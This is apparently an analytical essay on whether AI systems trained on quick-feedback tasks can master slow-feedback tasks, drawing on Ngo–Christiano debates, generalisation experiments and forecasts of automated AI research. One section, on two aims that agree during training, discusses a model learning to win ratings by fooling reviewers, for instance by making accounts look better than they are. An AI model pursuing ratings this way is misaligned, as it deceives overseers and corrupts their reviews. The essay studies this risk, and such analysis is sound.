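Ngo expected developers to teach models to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks with slow feedback. He doubted that a model could learn to do slow tasks by practising the same task over longer and longer periods, because the task changes as the period grows. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes is a very different task from reducing it over a year. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original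 research. Ngo allowed that prediction might be an exception, since forecasting next month and forecasting next year are recognisably the same activity.

On this view, the ability to follow instructions carries over from quick tasks to slow ones. After learning what words mean from ordinary text, a model can practise on thousands of different instructions, many of them in simulations. It can then follow an instruction whose results will take a year to appear. Ngo compared this to how people can enter an unfamiliar field and quickly learn its concepts from spoken explanations and feedback.

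Text also gives a model information about periods longer than any it has acted over. An agent that has practised only on one-hour tasks may have read hundreds of accounts of companies that expanded too fast. But an instruction to raise the year's profit gives the heating agent a goal, not information about whether customers will buy a boiler-replacement contract. Ngo's argument is therefore a better explanation of how a model could know what people want over a year than of how it would know what works.

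### Christiano's case for learning to plan ahead

Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making money over a year. He added that the 100-minute task is almost useless, except in areas such as day trading, where market prices immediately show what a position is worth. Developers will therefore want models that work over longer periods. The useful tasks will already involve preparing for the future and keeping options open, and he expected those skills to carry over to even longer periods.

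Christiano also thought a small amount of slow data might make up much of the difference. A model trained to predict one day ahead would probably fail at first at predicting 10 or 100 days ahead, but a moderate amount of further training could improve it greatly. Developers could also train a second model to predict deployment feedback and use its predictions to train the agent. Christiano considered 10,000 past one-year plans a realistic source of slow data, although he gave roughly even odds that useful long-term consequences would be far too expensive to use for training.

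Which side is right depends partly on how much the model has already learned. If it has learned how firms work and only needs to learn which results matter, a few hundred examples may be enough. If the slow task involves causes that the model's training never covered, a predictor trained on the same few hundred examples will not have learned about them either.

### How far is it from one month to two years?

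Christiano supported his view with an argument about scale. If training already works for periods from one second to one month, it has covered about six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Getting from one month to two years takes only about one more:

log₁₀(one month / one second) ≈ log₁₀(2,600,000) ≈ 6.4

log₁₀(two years / one month) = log₁₀(24) ≈ 1.4

The argument assumes that each tenfold increase is about equally hard. METR's data give some support for this assumption for task length but not for feedback delay. If time horizons double at a steady rate, each tenfold increase takes the same calendar time, about 23 months at the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

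Longer periods can also bring new kinds of events. The heating firm's own decisions might have effects like these:

| Time since the decision | Effects that may appear for the first time |
|---|---|
| An hour | A customer accepts or refuses a quote |
| A month | Overworked engineers start to make mistakes |
| A year | Customers on annual contracts renew or leave |
| Two years | Rivals copy the offer, and apprentices finish their training |

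One-month training episodes can include customer renewals, but no number of them will show how a renewal depends on a price the model set eleven months earlier. Short episodes may also miss rare events such as recessions. A recession that comes once a decade on average has less than a 1% chance of starting in a given month but about an 18% chance of starting within two years. Even 10,000 episodes will contain no recession if they all come from the same calm year.

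Some long tasks, however, are mostly short tasks joined together. Someone who understands how a train moves over one minute can work out most of what happens on a six-hour journey. Extra time can even make a task easier, because it lets an agent notice and correct mistakes. Orders of magnitude are a reasonable measure for tasks like these, but a poor one when the main effect of a decision appears only after training episodes end.

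The gap also depends on the longest delay in regular training. If that were the five hours between Cursor's releases, two years would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude longer, more than twice as many as in Christiano's example.

### Experiments with longer tasks

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. It joins school mathematics problems into chains in which each problem uses the previous answer. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. The 3-billion-parameter model received a reward only if the last answer was correct.

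Before training, it solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or 68.5%, of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap with a second factor:

probability of solving a two-problem chain = p² × σ₂

Here p is the accuracy on single problems, and σ₂ reflects the extra skill a chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The figures imply that σ₂ was about 0.51. The table shows the percentage of chains solved after different kinds of training.

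| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Gradually longer chains, up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Gradually longer chains, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems made the model better at them but left σ₂ at about 0.49. Training on gradually longer chains, up to five problems, raised it to 0.79. Training on chains of up to three problems also more than doubled success on chains of four and five, which the model had not yet practised. This supports Christiano's expectation that skills can carry over to somewhat longer tasks, but only once training includes tasks long enough to require the new skill.

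The carry-over weakened quickly as the chains got longer. Even after training on chains of up to five problems, the model solved only 2.2% of chains of eight. Larger models may do better than this small one. The longer chains also contained the same kinds of problems as the shorter ones, so they did not test what happens when a longer period brings new causes.

Gradual training works because it starts with short tasks, on which the model succeeds often enough to learn. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete a ten-step task only once in 1,024 attempts, so most batches would contain no successes. But the method needs scored practice at each length, and Motwani and colleagues used 200 training steps per length. If each training step had to wait three months for feedback, 200 of them would take 50 years.

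A simulator can shorten the wait for slow outcomes, but in SMB Bench the gain from practising only the end of each quarter was too uncertain to show that the practice carries over to the whole quarter.

### Learning to learn on the job

A model might instead carry over the ability to learn from experience in a new environment. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of related tasks. In one game, the model had to cross a grid while avoiding holes, using buttons labelled A, B, C and D. Each new environment changed which direction each button moved the model, so it had to learn the directions by trying the buttons. After each task, it could write itself a note for the next one.

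The training scored each attempt and each note by the average reward from that point on, including rewards from later tasks. This rewarded the model for exploring early and recording what it found. In a new environment, success rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. First-task success was limited because the model had no information about the directions in advance.

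If this skill carried over to real work, a planning agent could adapt to a particular heating firm without any change to its network. It might learn from its first month which customers complain and which engineers work fastest. Delay would still limit what it could learn about slower effects, because trying four annual plans takes four years, while playing four games takes minutes. Chen and colleagues leave open whether skills learned in games will help a real assistant or programming agent.

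Long tasks are also difficult for reasons other than the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to using agents widely is the gap between what a model can do in one step and what the whole system can reliably finish over many. That system includes the model's memory, its tools and the program that runs it, so better planning alone might not be enough.

### Carry-over to unfamiliar settings

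Training appears to carry over much better to harder tasks in a familiar setting than to tasks in a new one. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simulated settings, including online shopping, web search and household chores. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

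The researchers also trained each model in one setting and tested it in the other four. Across the ten models trained this way, scores rose by an average of about 46 percentage points in the training setting but only about 3 points in the others. The averages for the other settings ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, the larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%, while the smaller model's rose from 15.3% to 28.4%.

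Training in several settings gave better results overall, and it is closer to Ngo's proposal, which relies on a wide range of tasks. But five small settings offer a narrow range of practice compared with what AI companies can provide, and the study used older models that had more room to improve.

### Carry-over from checkable to uncheckable tasks

Unlike a mathematics problem, planning a firm's year also has no answer that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training carries over between tasks with and without checkable answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The conversation score in the table is how often another model preferred the tested model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

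| Prompts and reward | Mathematics score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, with answers checked | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, so skills did carry over to a task without checkable answers. But training on conversation itself produced more than twice the gain. Another model, trained with answer-checking on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3, still below the model trained on conversation.

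In the other direction, training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. A developer might therefore do better to include imperfectly scored business plans in training than to rely on mathematics alone. However, Yin and colleagues tested only single answers, and their conversation score measures an answer's immediate appeal to a judge. The advantage of training on conversation persisted with a different judge, but neither judge's scores measured whether following the advice would help anyone.

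How well training carries over also depends on the method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other tasks much better than training models to imitate worked solutions, which often made them lose other skills. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that imitating 5,000 mathematical solutions lowered their model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 43.4 to 10.1, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left it unchanged.

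Experience with commercial models has been mixed. In a podcast episode recorded in January 2026, 80,000 Hours said that training models to follow instructions had carried over remarkably well to nearly everything users asked for. Many in the industry had hoped for the same from training on mathematics and programming. During 2025, models became much better at those subjects but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee at an AI company considered the hope "basically ruled out".

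That verdict may have been too strong. In an update the following month, 80,000 Hours reported that new models had made large advances on long, independent computer tasks. The January episode had attributed earlier improvement on such tasks to direct training on them. If that also explains the new advances, the verdict still holds, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from direct practice rather than carry-over.

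In all of these experiments, models received their scores soon after finishing a task. The results provide evidence about longer, unfamiliar or uncheckable tasks, but not about consequences that take months to appear.

### Two aims that agree during training

A model might carry its skills over to slow tasks but use them for something other than what its developers intended. During training, following the instruction and doing what the instructor would rate highly usually lead to the same action, but they differ when the instructor can be fooled. If told to raise the heating firm's profit, a model trying to follow the instruction would try to raise it, while a model trying to get a high rating might also make the accounts look better than they were.

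Ngo thought the first aim was more natural for a model to learn. The model sees instructions and bases its actions on them, but it may never see its reward, and for much of training it may not even have a concept of reward. Early in training it is also bad at fooling people, so its aims may form before deception would increase its reward. He accepted that once it can fool people, training will favour whatever looks good to them.

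Christiano saw no reason to expect models to learn the first aim rather than the second. Doing what the instructor would rate highly is also a natural reading of "follow instructions", and it earns at least as much reward during training. He thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them, which suggested that they could learn a simple representation of the rating process. The difference between a one-year task and a ten-minute one doesn't favour either aim, because both would have to extend to equally unfamiliar situations.

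Suppose a developer trains a model on ratings given after one week and checks it with a thorough review after one year. Three possible aims would lead to these results:

| Aim the model learned | Rating after one week | Review after one year | Conduct that the review cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Good | Good | Good |
| Get a good rating after one week | Good | Often bad | Possibly bad |
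| Get a good rating from any review, whenever it happens | Good | Good | Possibly bad |

The one-year review can reveal the second aim, but it cannot distinguish the first from the third. The review is itself a rating, so a capable model whose aim is good ratings will try to pass it. A two-year review would have the same problem. Christiano therefore thought that good long-term results could not show which training methods produce the right aims.

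Ngo replied that the one-year review still narrows down what the model could be aiming for. If the model does well on one-year reviews without having trained on them, it cannot simply be seeking the one-week rating. The more the review differs from training, the fewer aims there are that conflict with what people want but would still lead the model to do well on both. He also thought that a model used mostly for separate tasks would need to be badly misaligned to carry out a systematic plan to deceive people.

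This is a good argument against many narrow aims, but it doesn't rule out the third aim in the table. How likely a model is to learn that aim depends on how training shapes a model's aims, which none of the experiments on carry-over measured. Christiano was undecided. Depending on whom he was arguing with, he defended odds of between 25% and 75% that developers who really tried would get models with the intended aims. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful while becoming only moderately smarter and then helps to train the next one.

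## The argument that slow feedback binds first

Several writers argue that AI must learn from slow results in the real world before it can reshape society, and that this will take many years. Developers would never need to train on results that take a year to arrive if everything a model learned on quick tasks carried over to slow ones, but these writers doubt that enough will.

### What it means for a limit to bind

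A limit binds at a given time if removing it would noticeably raise what AI systems can do at that time. To apply this to slow feedback, imagine that developers could learn the result of any decision immediately and for free, while everything else stayed the same. For any level of AI progress, or threshold,

delay caused by slow feedback = (date AI crosses the threshold with real feedback) − (date it would cross with instant, free feedback)

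If those dates were 2040 and 2032, slow feedback would delay AI by eight years. If both were 2040, perhaps because chips were scarce, slow feedback would not bind. The test can miss a limit when another limit causes the same delay. If scarce chips and slow feedback would each hold AI back until 2040, removing only one would not change the date.

### Three thresholds

"Reshaping society" could mean at least three things, and slow feedback might delay some of them much more than others.

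| Threshold | What would have to be true | When typical results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | AI systems do nearly all the work of designing, running and interpreting AI experiments | Minutes to months |
| Automating most remote work | AI systems can do most of the jobs that people can do from home | Minutes to years |
| Shifting important decisions to AI | Firms and governments usually follow AI's choices on prices, investments and policies | Months to decades |

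The last threshold differs from the others because AI could cross it without being good at the work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed a situation where people are chief executives on paper but must let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan thought the world was heading there gradually, over decades.

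Owners might hand over decisions because the advice sounds convincing or because they fear falling behind, and find out years later that the advice was bad. With instant feedback, they would have known before handing over. Slow feedback could therefore bring the handover forward, which would make the delay in the formula negative for this threshold.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

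1. To reshape society, AI systems must be good at tasks whose results appear slowly in the real world.
2. They can become good at those tasks only by practising them.
3. Past records, proxies and simulations cannot supply the practice.
4. Deployment can supply it, but only as fast as people adopt AI and results come in.

Reed comes closest to holding all four. He argues against the idea that a company could automate AI research inside its data centres and soon afterwards have AI that is superhuman at everything.

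Others make parts of the argument. Patel (2025) says in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models can't do most jobs because they can't learn on the job, but he rejects the idea that adoption is slow. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor emphasise the pace of deployment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan writes in the slides of the same title, which are based on the essay, that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". Ege Erdil counts real-world data among several bottlenecks in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, and expects the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years.

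### Does reshaping society require skill at slow tasks?

Reed says that an isolated data centre could not work out, for example, how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. All of these would depend on results that take a long time to arrive, but AI might reshape society through work that gives results sooner.

Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about this in their conversation. Cotra accepted that replacing every job would take a long time, because the most cautious adopters would set the pace. She was more concerned about where the first explosive effects would appear. AI companies might apply their systems almost entirely to AI research, and people who use AI to do harm would not wait for approval from regulators or customers.

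Narayanan replied that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effects on everyone else will be gradual. The reason he and Kapoor give in a later guide to AI as Normal Technology is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves. He said he would consider it very strong evidence against much of his view if AI companies began to trust their own systems with procurement, large sums of money and the work of team leaders. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads, under human supervision, about a quarter of its AI research, which partly fits that description.

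Erdil instead argues that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI is unlikely to master it much earlier. He adds that research needs data and computation for experiments, which extra thinking cannot replace. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI algorithms speeds up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He calls his arguments on this point "not very strong".

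His 20-year forecast depends mainly on money and computation. He estimated that AI revenue would have to reach about $20 trillion a year to match the wages of the world's remote workers. At Nvidia's past growth rate, that would take seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow because the company had recently been adding a steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. Nvidia has grown faster than that. Fortune reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year, about two and a half times the increase the steady trend would have produced (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*).

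If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in less than six years. If the growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed, it would take about 16 years. Neither calculation depends on how soon AI systems learn the results of their decisions, so the forecast only weakly supports the argument about feedback.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim that counts against this argument. In passages quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they say that chance plays such a large part in events such as elections that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could. They say much the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even instant feedback would add little to AI's skill at these tasks, so slow feedback would not be what limits it.

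The argument may be wrong about persuasion, where some feedback is fast. An AI that asks people for donations learns within minutes whether each person gives, so it could practise on thousands of people in a day and might become much better than human fundraisers. If so, AI could become good at something that matters to society without waiting for slow feedback.

### Does the skill require practice?

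Models are good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, and Reed thinks this mostly reflects what they have practised. He points out that few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that beats Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but consistently loses at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers. The company says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct one failure in a leading model.

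He also explains that programming is an exception because the internet contains vast amounts of actual code, while for most other work it has only descriptions, comments and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can therefore write good advice about a board game and still play it badly.

Patel makes a similar point with a story about a dinner where a biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agrees, but says that a job consists of hundreds of such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody will build a training programme for each. People are valuable because they learn such tasks as they work.

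He also argues that AI companies' spending shows they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. If they did, it would be a waste of money to pay for environments in which models practise using web browsers and spreadsheets. But the companies may want products to sell in the meantime, and teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

The most obvious objection is that people manage long projects after very few attempts. Someone who has never run a heating firm can take one over without first practising on many others. A reader of Second Thoughts made the same point about cars, arguing that teenagers learn to drive in a few tens of hours, so self-driving cars must have taken so long because the technology was poor.

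Patel accepts this objection. He thinks AI will be transformative once it learns as people do, and in December 2025 he expected that to take another five to ten years. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that June, he had given even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that he gave even odds by the end of 2028, because automated programmers would speed up the research. Patel therefore sees the need to practise each task as a weakness of current models, which he expects to disappear.

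Reed is less willing to give up the premise, because he doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without testing them on varied real problems. His answer is only partly convincing, since a developer can test how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games, which give results in minutes. But the developer can't learn from such games whether the method also works when results are late and noisy and depend on many decisions.

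The comparison with people also leaves out the slow trial and error by others that produced some of what looks like quick learning. A new manager has spent years watching other managers and has inherited customs that survived because firms with worse ones closed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote another reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. He considers both differences a matter of degree, and models are improving at both.

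Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each operation as a person does, it would quickly become far more capable than any person. But it could not work out by thinking alone whether customers will renew a contract that nobody has offered them yet.

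### Can developers get the practice without waiting?

Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed thinks most important tasks have none, because nobody has recorded the steps people take for tasks such as raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group. He doesn't think simulation can substitute for these records, for the reasons given earlier. According to Second Thoughts, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that firms keep much valuable knowledge secret, employees never write down much of the rest, and privacy law restricts what developers can use.

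They also give an example of misleading records. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Cotra and Narayanan discussed how better learning might get around the shortage. Cotra suggested that after ten million attempts at various video games, a model might need only 10,000 long, real-world examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or an engineer. The numbers are illustrative, but 10,000 is also Christiano's estimate of how many past one-year plans developers could realistically collect. If Cotra is right, existing records might be enough for familiar kinds of work.

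She also suspected that current agents are unreliable because they lack one or two particular abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that they would become reliable once they gained these abilities. Many people assume instead that making agents reliable will take huge amounts of data from real use.

Narayanan agreed that strong carry-over from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He would be most persuaded by an experiment in which developers created, almost entirely in a laboratory, a real-world ability such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. As of April 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone would make agents reliable enough.

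Reed's claim that the relevant data don't exist is therefore too strong for ordinary work. It is much more convincing for decisions nobody has made yet, which become more common as AI changes how firms work. Reed credits the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley with the related point that the tasks in an economy shift as people adopt AI, so a developer may not know which task to prepare a model for next until people are using the current model.

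### How fast can deployment supply it?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a limit on the speed of deployment contrasts self-driving cars with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself and, according to Second Thoughts, surpassed every human at chess in three hours. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

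Some faults appear only in use, as when Waymo's driverless taxis began honking at one another in the middle of the night at a parking lot where they waited for passengers. Mistakes do far more harm in areas such as medicine and economic policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse to let AI developers expand their experiments quickly. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that the severity of mistakes explains much of where agents succeed. A research assistant that writes a poor report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing.

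Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for AI's limited use outside programming. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. An AI worker as capable as a person could read a firm's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had worked well instead of risking a bad hire. Patel concludes that firms buy little AI labour because models are not yet good enough.

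As evidence, Patel said in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too small to match the wages of knowledge workers. In August 2026, Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That figure alone is about a 300th of Erdil's $20 trillion, so Patel's argument from low revenue is weaker than when he made it.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, share much of Reed's reasoning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) but reach a far more optimistic conclusion. They agree that AI must learn from the effects of its actions in the world, and they argue that a model trained on experts' opinions of its ideas can't discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate.

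But Silver and Sutton expect this experience to be plentiful. They write that once agents can act in the world, there will be "no shortage of grounded signals", such as profit, sales, exam results, energy use and heart rate. If a user asked for help with fitness, a network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture based on the user's satisfaction. Each agent would learn continuously for months or years instead of starting afresh with every conversation. They think current technology is already a sufficient foundation.

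Their strongest example of learning from experience, however, gets its feedback almost immediately. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to test them. Their examples from daily life mix quick signals with slow ones. Heart rate can be measured tonight, but heart disease may take twenty years to appear, so heart rate is another proxy. They also suggest that an agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide levels as its reward. There is only one atmosphere, and many other things affect it, so the agent would get a single noisy result each year.

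Deployed copies of a model could also combine what they learn from many different jobs, so that one system in effect learns every job at once. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It could happen without further improvement in algorithms.

Pooling experience across copies of an agent provides more samples but not more rounds of feedback. Suppose a million small firms use the same planning agent for five years. If a problem affects one firm in 10,000 each year, the copies will encounter it about 100 times a year, whereas a thousand copies would have less than a 10% chance of encountering it at all in a given year. But all million firms go through the same five years, with the same recession if there is one, and the copies still get only five rounds of annual plans.

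In his reply to Patel, the *AI 2027* author described companies updating their models weekly, and eventually daily, with data from real jobs. More frequent updates would not shorten the wait for each year's results.

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new. This would make it harder for a company to pull far ahead of its rivals, but it also means that AI could learn most of a job from a fairly small deployment.

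How much the missing rounds matter depends on the threshold. Much of what a remote worker learns on the job, such as how the boss likes a report or which supplier answers the phone, becomes clear within days. An AI could learn these lessons quickly from pooled experience, even if learning which long-term strategies work took years. An AI company could also run businesses itself instead of waiting for customers. Reed considers this a real possibility but points out that it would be expensive and that the businesses would still run in real time.

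### From quick output to late results

Programming is a test case for whether fast output leads to valuable results. In a 2025 passage that Second Thoughts quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI clearly excels at self-contained coding problems, but that its effect on real software engineering is hard to measure and appears modest.

This is the pattern the argument predicts. Models practise writing code that passes tests, and the gains shrink as the measure moves closer to what users want. But a simpler explanation fits equally well. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work in a software release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the time needed for a release falls to

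0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and the team can produce 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3 times as many releases. That is only a 30% increase, even if the code is excellent and the model has nothing to learn from slow feedback. The remaining time might go to reviewing code, agreeing on what to build, or waiting for other teams.

More software releases may not bring many more users. People have limited time to try new software, so if every developer releases more, each release may attract fewer users. Narayanan made a similar point when he asked how an AI that is good at running companies could give any company an advantage once every competitor has a copy. Programmers may also use AI for small projects that they never expected many people to want.

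A small effect across the economy may reflect light use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That corresponded to a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The figures are two years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

Even a firm that uses AI agents heavily might not earn more at first. The agents may not be good enough at the decisions that determine profit, perhaps because they have never learned from profits. But the firm may also have adopted them too recently to see much benefit, while already paying for software, training and reorganisation. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to reorganise the work. Competition may also lead the firm to pass its savings on to customers as lower prices, and managers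 may not know how much of a year's earnings came from AI.

A better test would compare products whose makers learn quickly how users respond, such as websites on which they run weekly experiments, with products whose makers wait a year or more to find out, such as software sold on annual contracts. The gap between faster coding and useful results should be much smaller for the websites if missing feedback causes it, and about the same for both kinds of product if reviews and meetings cause it.

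## The argument that quick feedback is enough

A company that runs weekly experiments on its website soon learns how users respond. AI companies get similarly quick feedback on much of their own research, and can often tell overnight whether a new way of training a small model beats the old one. AI might therefore reshape society before it has learned from slow results. AI systems could automate AI research and produce models that need very few slow results. AI systems could also stay mediocre at long-term decisions but still gain enormous influence by being extremely good at goals that people can measure quickly.

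### Automating AI research

Researchers can measure a program's speed in seconds, score a new model on a benchmark in hours, and compare two small training runs in a day or two. Developers can train models on these results, as they already do with programming. Once models do most of the research, they can improve how models learn. Those improved models would learn more from each example, so a few dozen annual plans might teach them what current models could not learn from thousands.

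If every step of the argument is correct, slow feedback will matter little soon after AI companies automate their research. Reed calls this "almost the default story of AI progress" but rejects the conclusion, arguing that isolated researchers would lack real problems to practise on.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells that story in detail. A fictional company builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. Its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because programming is just one part of research. The company then has large teams of copies work on research challenges and rewards them according to how impressive their results are. By the end of the year its models far surpass people.

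The scenario assumes that quick scores can teach good research judgment. But how impressive a result looks to an evaluator is only a proxy for its actual value. Models could learn to produce results that look important but contribute little to later research.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that we are close to automating AI research. When the programming benchmark SWE-bench appeared in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its problems, whereas Claude Mythos Preview solves 93.9%. These scores overstate the improvement somewhat, because OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and because code that passes the tests is often not good enough for maintainers to accept.

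*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also collects figures that AI companies have published about their own staff. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computation used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

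A researcher who adds eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending rather than the results. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a broader METR survey, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR trial found that AI had slowed programmers down.

The companies released more figures in September 2026. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully.

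So far, this activity has not clearly made AI improve faster. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. It may be too early to tell, since much of the automation is only months old and its benefits would appear in models the companies have not finished. But the figures would look the same if AI had taken over the easily checked parts of research and not the parts that limit how fast it advances.

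### Can the loop sustain itself?

Automating research would not by itself make progress accelerate, because discoveries usually get harder as a field advances. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They measure research progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation. In simplified form, their condition is

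return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They roughly estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The remaining term, the effect of capability on research productivity, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

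To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when nobody had good evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers have become four times as productive since then, the average gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This falls short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, so doubling their speed does not double research output.

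However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first 10 points, then to 4 times its original level over the last 6, the gain per point would be about 4% in the early period and 18% in the later one, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is a tenfold increase. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. If research effort has also grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, the threshold goes back up. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

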